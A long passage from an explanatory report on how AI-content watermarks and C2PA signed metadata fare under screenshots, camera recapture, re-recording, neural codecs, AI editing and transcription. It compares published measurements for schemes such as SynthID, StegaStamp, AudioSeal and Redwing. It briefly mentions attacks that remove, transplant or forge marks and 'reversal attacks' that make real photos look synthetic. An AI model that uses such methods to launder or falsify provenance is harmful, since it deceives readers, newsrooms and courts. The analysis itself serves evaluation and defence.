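Tancik and colleagues trained three more versions to see which parts of the simulation mattered, and photographed prints of their pictures with the phone. Without simulated distortions, the decoder read 49% of the bits, no better than guessing. Training with colour changes, noise and compression gave 51%, training with only perspective and blur gave 89%, and the full set gave 99%. The team also tested a rival scheme trained on more than a million photographs of screens, which read 93% of the bits from a screen but only 61% from a print. A mark that survives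 one kind of recapture can be nearly useless against another that its designers left out of the training.

Tancik and colleagues tested in favourable conditions, with cameras on tripods in a dark room with fixed lighting, and cropped the photographs by hand before straightening them. In handheld phone videos, a separate program had to find the picture, and it sometimes failed. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) objected that StegaStamp's simulated camera was too simple for many kinds of lighting and shadow. In *Sim-to-Real* (2025), Wu, Liao and colleagues criticised simulated cameras more generally. Formulas for camera distortion treat its parts as independent although they affect one another, while a network trained to imitate a camera needs many matched pairs of originals and photographs and may still miss some features of the distortion.

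Two 2026 papers give newer measurements. *TIACam* (Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong, 2026) tested phone photographs of more than 300 images on monitors and more than 200 prints in varied lighting, as well as screenshots and meme-style crops in which the picture sits among other content. *NiMark* (2026) tested photographs of a laptop screen taken with a Samsung phone from 30 centimetres away. The table shows the share of bits that the decoder read correctly. HiDDeN is an early scheme trained only for digital changes, while the other three were designed for camera capture.

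| Scheme | Screenshot (Tanvir and colleagues) | Photo of screen (Tanvir and colleagues) | Photo of print (Tanvir and colleagues) | Photo of screen (*NiMark*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 70.6% | 68.8% | 65.7% | Not tested |
| PIMoG | 78.6% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 93.1% |
| StegaStamp | 93.9% | 91.2% | 91.3% | 98.9% |
| Wu and colleagues' scheme | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 96.5% |

The screenshots did about as much damage as the camera. A plain screenshot would hardly affect the pixels, so most of this loss probably comes from the clutter, which makes it hard for the decoder to detect the picture's position and size.

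The two papers report widely different results for the same schemes. PIMoG's bit error rate was about 20% in one test and 7% in the other. Tanvir and colleagues shrank their images to 128 × 128 pixels, about a tenth of the pixel count that Tancik and colleagues designed StegaStamp for, and varied the devices and viewpoints more. A survival rate for "a photograph of a screen" therefore means little without the distance, angle, resolution and cropping method. *TIACam* and *NiMark* also propose their own methods, which scored higher, but these leave the picture unchanged and store a matching record elsewhere, so they are closer to fingerprints than to watermarks.

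A checker who knows what the message should be can recognise a long one even when nearly a third of its bits are wrong, but reading an unknown message, such as an identifier that leads back to lost metadata, requires nearly all the bits. An unmarked picture should match a given 100-bit message in about 50 places by chance, with a standard deviation of 5, so the z-test for green tokens works here too. HiDDeN's 69 correct bits in photographs of screens give a score of 3.8, just below the threshold of 4 in the text example, and StegaStamp's 91 give 8.2. With a 30-bit message, HiDDeN read about 21 bits correctly, which gives a score of only 2.2. These scores are approximate because, as *SynthID-Image* warns, the bits a decoder reads do not behave like fair coin flips, so a provider should set its threshold on real unmarked pictures.

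### What Google has tested

SynthID-Image uses the same basic design, in which an encoder marks the finished picture and a decoder reads the mark. Google chose this approach because one encoder can mark the output of all its current and future image models. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos with SynthID, and that OpenAI and NVIDIA had adopted it.

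Google's threat model separates everyday changes from attacks. The mark should almost always survive changes that anyone can make on a phone, such as resizing, compression and photo filters. Attackers may want to remove or forge a mark. They differ in computing power and in access, from seeing only the service's answers to having the entire model. Google considers perfect security impossible and mainly aims to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. Google DeepMind (2024) had already said that SynthID was not built to directly stop motivated adversaries.

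*SynthID-Image* reports tests of everyday changes on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of transformation, each at random strengths and at its most severe. The detection threshold allowed an average false-positive rate of 0.1% across the severe versions. The table gives true-positive rates for these versions. WAM is a watermark from Meta.

| Kind of change | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
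| Colour | 100% | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as rotation and cropping | 99.97% | 76.0% | About 16% |
| Combinations | 98.1% | 56.0% | About 27% |
| All | 99.7% | 83.4% | About 67% |

StegaStamp survives cameras well but did less well on spatial changes in Google's test, probably because Tancik and colleagues straightened their photographs before decoding and Google did not straighten its test images. Rotations and flips also go beyond the modest corner shifts used in StegaStamp's training.

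StegaStamp also has the most visible mark. When people in Google's study looked for flaws in marked and unmarked pictures, shown separately, StegaStamp added the most flaws and SynthID-O the fewest. A stronger pattern is easier for both the decoder and people to detect, so robustness figures are only comparable between marks of similar visibility. Nearly uniform pictures, simple logos and pixel art leave few places to hide a pattern, and Google may leave such pictures unmarked.

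The results are very good, but they apply to SynthID-O, a variant Google offers to partners. *SynthID-Image* gives no detection rates for the version used on Google's own images. Google also tested its own product and chose the transformations, although it published the comparison in unusual detail.

The six kinds of change don't include recapture by a camera. A photograph of a screen combines several of them, so the 98.1% for severe combinations is encouraging. But the criticism of StegaStamp's simulated camera was reasonable, and a digital combination may omit whatever makes a real photograph difficult. The changes also affect the message more than the detection score. After severe combinations, SynthID-O's decoder read 89.5% of its 136 bits correctly, which leaves about 14 errors. Google separates detection from decoding, so the detector can still report a watermark when its message is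 unreadable.

Journalists have tried the public version of the detector, which is available through the Gemini chatbot. The Intercept (2026) uploaded a picture that the White House had posted on X, along with a cropped and re-encoded copy, and got different answers from repeated checks. Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini could mix up results within a single chat. These failures may come from the chatbot rather than from damage to the mark, so they are weak evidence of how conversion affects it. They still matter to users, who see only the chatbot's answer. Lead Stories also notes that Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, and that checking for a SynthID mark from ChatGPT requires OpenAI's separate detector. Gemini would therefore find no mark in a photographed ChatGPT image even if the mark had survived.

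There appear to be no large public tests of any deployed AI watermark on printed or re-photographed pictures. Such tests would be fairly easy to run. Tancik and colleagues needed only 105 images and ordinary office equipment, and a provider could publish detection rates without releasing its decoder.

### Video and the problem of timing

Video gives a detector many more frames than a single image does, but recording the video again changes their timing. A screen recorder captures frames at its own rate, so it may capture some twice and miss others. If the decoder reads a certain part of the message from the hundredth frame, one extra frame near the start misaligns everything after it.

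*Asymmetric Phase Coding Video Watermarking* (2026) reports a test of screen recording. The researchers played three marked clips in an ordinary video player, captured the display with a screen recorder and compressed the result. The recordings had 255 frames for every 240 in the original. The decoder read between 99.4% and 100% of the bits correctly and rejected all the unmarked recordings. This version of the mark relied on runs of frames; another that relied on frame numbers failed on all three clips.

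The test used only three clips. The display was virtual, so no light or lens was involved, which makes the test the video equivalent of a screenshot. Even so, according to the paper, earlier published evaluations of video watermarks had not actually displayed a video and captured it. *SPDMark* (2025), for example, approximates a screen recording in software by shrinking the video to 70% of its resolution, enlarging it again, adding noise, darkening the edges slightly and compressing the result.

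Filming a screen adds further problems. Most phone sensors read a picture row by row, so one recorded frame may contain the top of one screen frame and the bottom of the next. *Revelio* (2025) describes a system designed for this situation, which lets viewers open a link by pointing a phone at a television. It hides a small amount of data in rapid changes that a phone camera can detect but the eye averages out. It shows that hidden data can pass from a screen to a camera, at least when the designers build the whole system around that step and keep the message short.

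Google puts its SynthID mark into each frame of a video separately. The mark should therefore survive added or dropped frames, since the detector can examine any frame on its own. There seem to be no published detection rates for SynthID video filmed off a television with a phone.

### When another model redraws the picture

Many people now edit pictures by asking an AI model to change the background or remove a stranger. This can erase a watermark that would have survived printing, even if the user has never heard of watermarks.

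Most image models use diffusion. They learn to remove noise from pictures, and they create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. To edit an existing picture, a model typically adds noise to it first and then removes the noise while following the user's instruction. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, analyse what this does to a mark. If x is the marked picture and ε is random noise, the noisy version is

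√ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

where ᾱ falls from 1 towards 0 as the edit becomes stronger. Suppose ᾱ is 0.5 and the mark is a fiftieth as strong as the picture's own contrast. Both square roots are then about 0.71, so the noise is about as strong as the picture and fifty times as strong as the mark.

The noise alone might not defeat a detector that adds up evidence over hundreds of thousands of pixels. The second step, in which the model redraws the picture, does more damage. The model has learned what pictures look like, so it can reconstruct a face or a tree from the noisy image. It has not learned the watermark, so it removes that faint pattern along with the noise and fills in plausible skin or leaves with new fine detail.

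A camera blurs and distorts the watermark and the scene together, and an encoder can learn to use patterns coarse enough to survive this. An AI image model has learned what pictures look like, so it keeps whatever belongs in a picture and discards the rest, including the watermark. Training a watermark to survive blur, noise and compression therefore does not prepare it for an AI edit. Small edits can also remove the watermark, because a model asked to change one corner may rebuild the pixels of the whole picture.

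The argument is plausible, but Qi and colleagues provide no measurements to support it. They state that the values in all their tables are hypothetical, chosen to match trends in earlier work. Their theory also describes faint pixel patterns in general, so a particular mark may do better. Google tested SynthID-Image against some weak forms of redrawing, in which a network compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and says it made the mark robust to them. It gives no separate detection rates for these tests or for stronger models. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate removal, which goes further than everyday editing, and report in *MARKNULL* a 100% success rate in defeating Google's deployed mark.

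### Marks inside the generator

One response is to build the mark into the process that generates the picture. Tree-Ring, a scheme from 2023, marks the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. According to *FARI* (2026), it places a pattern of concentric rings in the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. The model then turns the noise into a picture as usual. To find the mark, a detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then looks for the rings. A related scheme, Gaussian Shading, writes a message of several bits into the noise without changing its overall statistics.

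The starting noise influences the whole picture, so the mark is more than a faint layer that a model can strip off. But the detector has to reconstruct the noise from whatever copy it receives, and *FARI* describes geometric changes as a weakness of both approaches. A photograph taken at an angle would probably need straightening first. Running a diffusion model backwards also takes much more computation than a single pass through a decoder. Google expects platforms to check far more pictures than its models generate, so the extra computation was one of its reasons for marking pictures after generation.

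Stable Signature, also from 2023, adds its watermark at a later stage of generation. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder network then turns into pixels. Stable Signature retrains this decoder, which is separate from the one that reads watermarks, so that every picture it produces carries the same signature. Like te Lintelo and colleagues' text mark, the watermark is built into the model's weights, so downloaded copies include it, but anyone who has the weights can change them.

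Neither scheme appears in the camera tests by Tanvir and colleagues or in *NiMark*, so it is unclear how they compare with StegaStamp after printing. Both mark only pictures made by their own generator. If a different model redraws such a picture, it starts from its own noise or uses its own decoder, and Qi and colleagues accept that these marks may fail too. If the second model belongs to a company that marks its output, the new picture carries that company's mark instead, as with text that Gemini has rewritten.

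Qi and colleagues also suggest training marks against AI edits, as StegaStamp's designers trained theirs against a simulated camera. But editing models change much faster than cameras, so a mark trained against this year's models may not survive edits by next year's. A provider cannot strengthen the marks in pictures already in circulation, but it can keep improving the detector, which helps as long as some trace of the mark remains.

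## What happens to marks when sound is re-recorded or content changes format?

A watermark in sound can survive re-recording, as Cinavia's did. There is less evidence about marks designed for AI speech, because most researchers test them by altering files in software, and few play the sound aloud and record it again. The effects of changing format are easier to predict. Transcribing speech removes any mark hidden in the sound but keeps the words, and so keeps any mark in the choice of words.

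### Two ways to mark sound

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a speech watermark developed largely at Meta. A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave, here 16,000 times a second. AudioSeal's generator network takes the speech as input and produces a second, much quieter recording of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked speech. A detector network then estimates the probability that each sample carries the mark. If the average probability exceeds a threshold, the recording counts as marked.

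AudioSeal's mark is hard to hear because people do not notice a quiet sound that occurs at the same time and in the same frequency range as a louder one, an effect called auditory masking. During training, a program splits the speech and the mark into frequency bands and short time windows, and penalises the generator most where the mark is loud relative to the speech. As with StegaStamp, the program also distorts the marked recording before passing it to the detector. It also replaces random stretches with unmarked speech or silence, which trains the detector to locate the mark. AudioSeal can find one marked second in a ten-second clip, so it could expose a synthetic phrase spliced into a real interview.

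Tai and Mansour (2019), in *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation*, used an older method, called spread spectrum, at Amazon. They wanted a mark that one device could play and another could pick up across a room. Their encoder cuts the sound into short blocks and describes each block as a sum of waves with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on. It then adds a faint secret pattern w, scaled by a constant η, so that each strength x_k becomes x_k + ηw_k. The standard test multiplies each received value y_k by the matching value of the pattern and adds up the products:

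ρ = Σ y_k w_k

Ordinary sound is unrelated to the pattern, so its contributions to the sum mostly cancel out. The mark adds ηw_k² at every position, which is never negative, so its contributions build up, much as a small excess of green tokens builds up over a long text.

### From loudspeaker to microphone

A loudspeaker plays some frequencies more faintly than others. *ReplayFactor* (2026) finds that two loudspeakers playing the same utterance to the same phone weakened the sound above 4,000 hertz in different ways. Among recording devices, smart glasses tended to distort speech more than phones did. A mark mainly in the high frequencies may therefore survive one combination of loudspeaker and recorder but not another.

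Echo does more complicated damage because it weakens some frequencies and strengthens others. Suppose a reflection from a wall travels 34 centimetres further than the direct sound, so it arrives about a millisecond late. At 500 hertz, a millisecond is half a cycle, so the peaks of the reflection meet the troughs of the direct sound and weaken it. At 1,000 hertz, it is a full cycle, so the two reinforce each other. A real room has many reflections, which in effect multiply each value y_k by an unknown number α_k that may be positive or negative. The standard score becomes roughly η Σ α_k w_k², and the positive and negative terms cancel.

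Tai and Mansour solved this by putting the same pattern into several blocks and comparing the blocks with each other instead of with the stored pattern. For two blocks a and b, the mark contributes

Σ y_k^a y_k^b ≈ η² Σ α_k² w_k²

The new score squares each α_k, the factor by which the room multiplies a value, so the mark's contributions are all positive. If the room multiplies one value by 0.8 and another of equal strength by −0.8, their contributions cancel in the standard score, but both count as 0.64 in the new one. However, the new score can also pick up sound that resembles itself from one block to the next, such as a held chord. The encoder therefore flips the sign of the pattern in some blocks according to a secret sequence, and the decoder flips the corresponding products back. The mark's contributions stay positive, while the chord's get random signs and tend to cancel.

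Re-recording also affects timing, because a recording may start at any point and the player's and recorder's clocks run at slightly different speeds. In Tai and Mansour's example, a difference of 100 parts per million shifts a recording made at 48,000 samples a second by up to 4.8 samples every second, or 6 milliseconds after a minute. Their detector tolerates about 5 milliseconds of misalignment when each block of the pattern lasts 10 milliseconds, so it has to work on short stretches. In their tests, detection was almost perfect once the mark lasted longer than 0.8 seconds, and a one-second mark tolerated clock differences of up to about 300 parts per million. These results come from applying the measured echoes of rooms to files in software, although Tai and Mansour also built a live demonstration with ordinary loudspeakers and microphones.

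Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *DeAR*, tested whether a mark survives re-recording. They trained it with a simulated re-recording that added room echo, removed frequencies below 1,000 and above 4,000 hertz, and added random noise. They then played 200 marked pieces of music through a consumer loudspeaker and recorded them with a consumer microphone. The decoder read 99.2% of the bits correctly at 5 centimetres and 98.6% at 20 centimetres, compared with 77.1% and 56.0% for two earlier schemes.

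These results are encouraging, but 20 centimetres is closer than most people hold a phone to a loudspeaker, and the test used only one pair of devices. Liu and colleagues also tried several alignments of each recording and kept the one with the most correct bits, which requires already knowing the message. An investigator checking for a particular 100-bit message could do this, and even 77 correct bits would be 5.4 standard deviations above chance. But trying many alignments also raises the best score of an unmarked recording, so the detection threshold would have to be higher.

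*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026), which describes a phone system to counter voice scams, reports 97% detection accuracy in an office. Research on passive detectors has used far more varied equipment. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents 132.5 hours of real and synthetic speech re-recorded with 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. Playing marked speech through the same range of equipment could show how much the results for watermarks depend on the devices.

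### Digital tests and neural codecs

Most of the larger comparisons test marks in software rather than by physically re-recording the sound. *AudioMarkBench* (2024), the first systematic benchmark, applied 15 kinds of alteration to three methods and found that the marks were not robust. Under some alterations, survival also depended on the speaker's sex and language. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to ten methods but simulated the recording and transmission.

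Neural codecs are the biggest problem in recent tests. A codec compresses sound and rebuilds it. Older codecs, such as MP3, save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) points out that this already conflicts with watermarking, which often uses similar models of hearing to decide where to hide information.

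A neural codec compresses much further. An encoder network summarises each short stretch of sound as a list of numbers, then replaces the list with the closest entry in a fixed codebook. In most designs, a second codebook describes what the first entry missed, a third describes what is still missing, and so on. The compressed file contains only the index numbers of these entries, and a decoder network builds a new waveform from them. Uncompressed speech at 24,000 samples a second takes 384,000 bits a second with 16-bit samples. The neural codec Mimi can encode it at about 1,100 bits a second, roughly 350 times fewer.

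*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) measured how this affects marks, using 1,000 speech clips of up to ten seconds. It compared AudioSeal and WavMark, an earlier neural scheme, with a new mark trained to survive Mimi and another codec, SNAC. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, with each codec's bit rate in kilobits per second.

| Conversion | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's mark |
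|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| MP3 (32) | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Opus (32) | 100% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Simulated room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| DAC, neural (8) | 100% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| EnCodec, neural (6) | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer, neural (4) | 2.2% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| NanoCodec, neural (1.89) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 77.2% |
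| Mimi, neural (1.1) | 1.3% | 0.2% | 83.6% |

Ordinary compression did not reduce detection of AudioSeal. Among the older codecs, only Ogg Vorbis affected WavMark, lowering its detection rate to 83.0% at the lower of two quality settings. Opus, which online meetings use, left both marks fully detectable, and *StreamMark* (2026) also reports near-perfect recovery of its own mark after Opus. But a single pass through Mimi or NanoCodec cut detection of both marks to about 1%, the rate that unmarked speech would produce. Mimi's design probably explains part of this, because its developers trained it to produce natural-sounding speech without requiring the new waveform to match the old one.

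Juvela's mark did much better on the neural codecs, including NanoCodec, which played no part in its training. It did worst on echo, so it would probably be a poor choice for speech that someone plays aloud. WavMark's 100% on echo is weaker evidence than it looks, because Juvela assumed that the decoder knew where each one-second segment of the mark began. In San Roman and colleagues' own tests, which used a software echo effect, AudioSeal scored higher than WavMark. A claim that a mark survives echo therefore needs to specify the kind of echo and whether the decoder had to find the timing itself.

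As with SynthID-O, the message a mark carries is lost more easily than the mark itself. In *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) at Sony tested four schemes against 20 digital distortions. After the audio passed through a higher-fidelity version of DAC, AudioSeal's decoder read about half of the bits correctly, no better than guessing, and never recovered a full 16-bit message. In Juvela's test, which used a different version of the codec, the detector still found AudioSeal's mark every time.

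Özer and colleagues also turned the waveform upside down, a change that listeners cannot hear and that a loudspeaker with reversed wiring makes. AudioSeal's decoder then read only 18% of the bits correctly. Since it read most bits as their opposites, a checker could presumably fix this by testing both the recording and an inverted copy. Retraining AudioSeal on the distortions also mostly solved the problem, but the retrained version still recovered no full messages after compression with the DAC codec.

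### A mark in the sounds a model chooses

Özer and colleagues argue that watermarks and codecs work against each other. A watermark adds information that people cannot hear, and an ideal codec discards everything that people cannot hear, so it would remove the watermark.

This is a strong argument against marks added to a finished recording, but it applies less well to marks that a model adds while generating speech. The model can generate a sentence in many slightly different, equally natural ways, and a secret key can influence which one it produces. Listeners can hear the differences but have no reason to think a mark caused them. A codec has to keep those differences to reproduce the speech faithfully.

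Many speech models generate speech as tokens, which are entry numbers in a neural codec's codebook. A provider can therefore mark the speech by favouring some tokens over others, as a green list does for text. But the detector receives sound and has to convert it back into tokens, and some tokens change in the process even if nobody has altered the recording.

Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, made use of the fact that a token usually turns into one of a few others that sound similar. Their scheme, Redwing, works as follows:

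1. The researchers pass 20 hours of speech through the codec and count how often each token turns into each other token.
2. They give every token a numerical value, choosing the values so that tokens that often replace each other have similar ones.
3. A secret key assigns a plus or a minus to each frame of the speech, which lasts 80 milliseconds in their main test. The model favours tokens with high values in plus frames and low values in minus frames.
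4. The detector converts the sound back into tokens and checks whether their values rise and fall with the key.

If a token changes into a similar one, most of its contribution to Redwing's mark survives, whereas with a green list the replacement is green only by chance. Lee and colleagues tested both methods on 600 spoken answers from Moshi, a conversational model that uses Mimi. After eight passes through Mimi, the detector found Redwing's mark in 80.7% of the answers and the green-list mark in 8.3%. Most of the answers in which it missed Redwing's mark lasted four seconds or less.

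They also found that repeated passes through a codec can make a detector flag unmarked speech, which detection rates alone would not show. They set each detector's threshold once, on unaltered speech, as a platform would have to if it did not know a recording's history. After eight passes through EnCodec, AudioSeal's detector flagged 82.3% of marked answers but also 75.3% of unmarked ones. The codec had raised the scores of all speech, so a detection was almost no evidence of a mark. Eight passes are more than most recordings go through, but a court or newsroom would need to know that this can happen.

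Redwing has the opposite weaknesses to AudioSeal. Cropping, a change of speed or a shift of less than one frame makes most of its mark unreadable, because the detector then cuts the sound into frames at the wrong places. A person recording a loudspeaker will rarely start at exactly the right moment, so the detector would probably miss Redwing's mark in such a recording unless it tried many starting points. Lee and colleagues suggest using both kinds of mark together but have not tested how they interact. *SSTMark* (2026) describes another speech mark, tied to the content of the speech. It was the most robust on average across many alterations, but in unaltered recordings its detector missed the mark more often than several rival detectors missed theirs.

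### When speech becomes text, or text becomes speech

A transcript contains no sound, so neither AudioSeal nor Redwing can survive transcription. But if a watermarked language model wrote the script, the words may still carry its mark. The 200-token text in the green-list example was 70% green and scored 5.7. If speech recognition gets 5% of the tokens wrong, each error can change the colour of two tokens, the wrong one and the one after it, and the score falls to about 5.1. If the green list depends on the four preceding tokens, each error can change the colour of five tokens, and the score falls to about 4.4. Punctuation errors would lower the score further, because commas are tokens too and the transcriber has to guess where the writer put them.

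Length is a bigger obstacle. People speak about 150 words a minute, so 200 tokens take about a minute to say. A ten-second clip contains about 33 tokens and would score 2.3 even with a perfect transcript. The word-choice mark could therefore help identify an AI-written speech or podcast, but not a short voice message.

What transcription preserves also depends on where the deception lies. If someone clones a politician's voice to read a script that a person wrote, the transcript carries neither a mark nor the fake voice, but a newspaper could still print the words as a genuine quotation.

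A recording of a watermarked text being read aloud has an acoustic mark only if a speech program reads the text and adds one. A checker can still transcribe the recording and test the words for the text watermark. Finding it would suggest that an AI system helped to write the script, but would not show whether the voice is real. The result would be the same whether a news presenter or a cloned voice read a watermarked bulletin.

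Text in a screenshot is easier to recover than speech because the picture shows the punctuation and spelling. A text-recognition program produces nearly the same words in the same order, so the word-choice mark should survive almost intact. The extracted text loses the original file's signed record and any watermark in the picture's pixels. It would also lose a mark made of invisible characters, since a screenshot captures only what the screen displays.

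AI dubbing translates the words, which removes nearly all of a word-choice mark, and speaks them in newly generated audio, which does not carry the original acoustic mark. Any mark in the dubbed version comes from the dubbing system.

| Mark | Conversion | Result | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | Re-recording through air | Can survive | Training can prepare it for echo, filtering and noise | Measured at up to 20 cm by Liu and colleagues |
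| Acoustic | Low-bitrate neural codec | Usually lost if added after generation | The codec builds a new waveform | Measured by Juvela and Lee and colleagues |
| Acoustic | Transcription | Lost | Text contains no sound | Inferred |
| Word choice | Reading aloud, then transcription | Mostly kept in long texts | Most words stay the same | Inferred |
| Word choice | Text recognition from a screenshot | Kept | Nearly all words stay the same | Inferred |
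| Word choice | AI dubbing | Mostly lost | Translation replaces the words | Inferred from tests on text |
| Pixel | Text recognition from a screenshot | Lost | Text contains no pixels | Inferred |
| Signed metadata | Any of these | Lost | The new file lacks the record | Inferred |

The inferred loss of acoustic and pixel marks is practically certain because the new format cannot hold them. The inferred survival of word-choice marks is less certain because it depends on how many errors the transcription or text-recognition program makes and how those errors affect the watermark. A noisy recording or a blurred photograph of a page could produce far more errors than a clean one.

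## What does signed metadata prove after a screenshot or a photograph of a screen?

A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file with no signed record, so signed metadata proves nothing about it. If a camera that signs its pictures photographs a screen, the photograph has a genuine signed record, but the record proves only that the camera took the picture, not that the scene was real.

### Assertions, hash, signature and trust list

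C2PA calls its signed record a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, describes how a camera or program makes one:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture and what edits followed.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short number that in practice only those exact bytes produce, and stores it as another assertion.
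3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds all of this in the file, along with a certificate that identifies the signer and, if possible, a timestamp from an independent authority.

A program called a validator checks the signature against the certificate, which is the same type browsers use to verify websites. It looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list, then recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one.

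A common hash has 256 bits, and changing a single pixel value changes about half of them. Comparing hashes therefore can't distinguish a slightly brighter picture from one with a different face in it, since neither matches. A forger could store a new hash, but that would change the claim and invalidate the signature, and the forger doesn't have the key to sign the changed claim in the signer's name.

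The record can survive an honest edit. A compatible editing program can keep the old manifest, list the original picture as an "ingredient", and sign a new manifest describing the change. A newspaper can crop a photograph and still show where it came from if every program used along the way supports the standard.

The hash can't cover the manifest, because the manifest is inside the file and contains the hash. The specification therefore lets the signing program exclude some bytes from the calculation. Anyone can change those bytes without affecting the hash.

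### What a missing record means

A screenshot doesn't copy an image's manifest, and platforms often drop the manifest when they recompress an upload, so it can be lost without anyone forging a signature or breaking cryptography. Goedecke describes sending a signed image as a Facebook message and finding no manifest in the downloaded copy. To keep manifests, platforms would have to change how they process images and to store tens or hundreds of kilobytes more per file. For a billion images a day, an extra 100 kilobytes each would add up to 100 terabytes daily.

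Text has the same problem. Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, added a way to embed a manifest in plain text as a sequence of invisible characters. Retyped copies and screenshots of the text don't contain these characters.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence "when present and silent when absent". Suppose that half of all pictures are AI-made, and that 90% of the AI images and 95% of the genuine photographs reach readers without a manifest. About 49% of the pictures without a manifest would be AI-made, so readers would learn almost nothing from its absence. Many AI images never had a manifest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only 18% of AI image generators used C2PA-style labels.

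Readers may still start to treat a missing record as suspicious once records become common. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect this in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, and point to people who film human rights abuses without a signing camera. Those recordings would look doubtful regardless of their content.

### Finding the record again

C2PA's remedy is the durable credential. The signer puts a copy of the manifest in an online repository and gives the picture a second link to it that doesn't depend on the file's exact bytes. The link can be a fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark containing an identifier. C2PA's definition requires only one of these, but NSA's *Content Credentials*, guidance published with foreign partners, describes durable credentials as using both.

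If a screenshot loses the manifest, a validator can read the identifier in the watermark, send it to the repository and retrieve the stored copy. This works only if the whole identifier is still readable, which is likely after a plain screenshot but less certain after a photograph of the screen or an AI edit.

A fingerprint lookup finds similar pictures as well as identical ones. Two photographers standing side by side at a press conference could take pictures that match the same entry. C2PA (2025) therefore recommends showing users the records found by fingerprint so they can review them manually.

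Both links also depend on somebody maintaining the repository and on the validator finding it. C2PA doesn't prescribe a central repository, and in 2025 its members were still discussing a decentralised way to find the right one. The validator could also retrieve a genuine record for the wrong picture. Nemecek and colleagues cite attacks that transplant a watermark from one image to another, and others that make a picture match another image's fingerprint.

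Even if the correct manifest is retrieved, it proves less about a screenshot than about the original, because it contains the original file's hash, which the screenshot doesn't match. The manifest shows that someone signed a picture linked to the screenshot. The reader has to judge whether the two images are the same, perhaps by comparing the screenshot with a thumbnail in the manifest.

### Which combinations give high confidence

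In Microsoft's study, Young and colleagues asked which results a validator could safely show to the public. They assumed that a secure online service had generated and signed the picture, added a watermark and stored a fingerprint. A later check of the manifest could then have three results, and checks of the watermark and fingerprint could each have five. After considering possible attacks and errors, the team counted 60 combinations of results.

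Only 20 of these give high confidence. In all 20, either the attached manifest is valid and its hash matches the file, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint can't give high confidence, although Young and colleagues consider it useful to forensic investigators.

The second situation still requires a matching hash, so it covers only a picture that has lost its manifest but is otherwise unchanged. This limits its use against laundering. The table applies the study's rules to common cases.

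| Copy of a signed AI image | Attached manifest | Stored manifest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Valid | Not needed | High |
| Manifest removed, remaining data unchanged | Missing | Watermark finds it, hash matches | High |
| Screenshot or recompressed upload | Missing | Watermark finds it, hash differs | Low |
| Copy with an unreadable watermark | Missing | Only the fingerprint finds it | Lowest |
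| Copy with no readable watermark or match | Missing | Not found | None |

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results. Platforms that followed this advice would show nothing for most screenshots, even when the watermark was readable.

This caution is a response to what the study calls reversal attacks, which make real pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look real. In one example, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photograph. The tool correctly adds a watermark and a record of the edit. A validator that reads only the watermark may then label the photograph AI-generated, and a politician could use the label to dismiss a real event. A full manifest could show the original and the edited area.

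This is a good reason not to display "AI-generated" based on a watermark alone, but a weaker reason to display no label at all. A label such as "contains an AI watermark; extent of editing unknown" would be accurate for both a laundered fake and the slightly edited photograph, though readers might not notice how it differs from "AI-generated".

### A genuine signature on a fake scene

Some cameras now sign photographs as they take them, which should make it harder to pass off a fake as a photograph. Leica's M11-P, from October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do this, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and phones such as Google's Pixel 10 followed. But an ordinary offline camera stores its signing key where its owner may be able to access it. Young and colleagues conclude that such devices can't support high-confidence results unless they have secure hardware.

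Newer designs address this. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a protected path from the camera sensor to a secure part of the processor, which signs the picture. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes Apple Reference Images, a system in which the sensor has its own private key that Apple says never leaves it. The sensor signs the raw image, and a separate secure processor signs a commitment to that signature together with camera metadata. Apple's servers check both signatures, develop the raw data into a viewable picture and arrange for a final signature.

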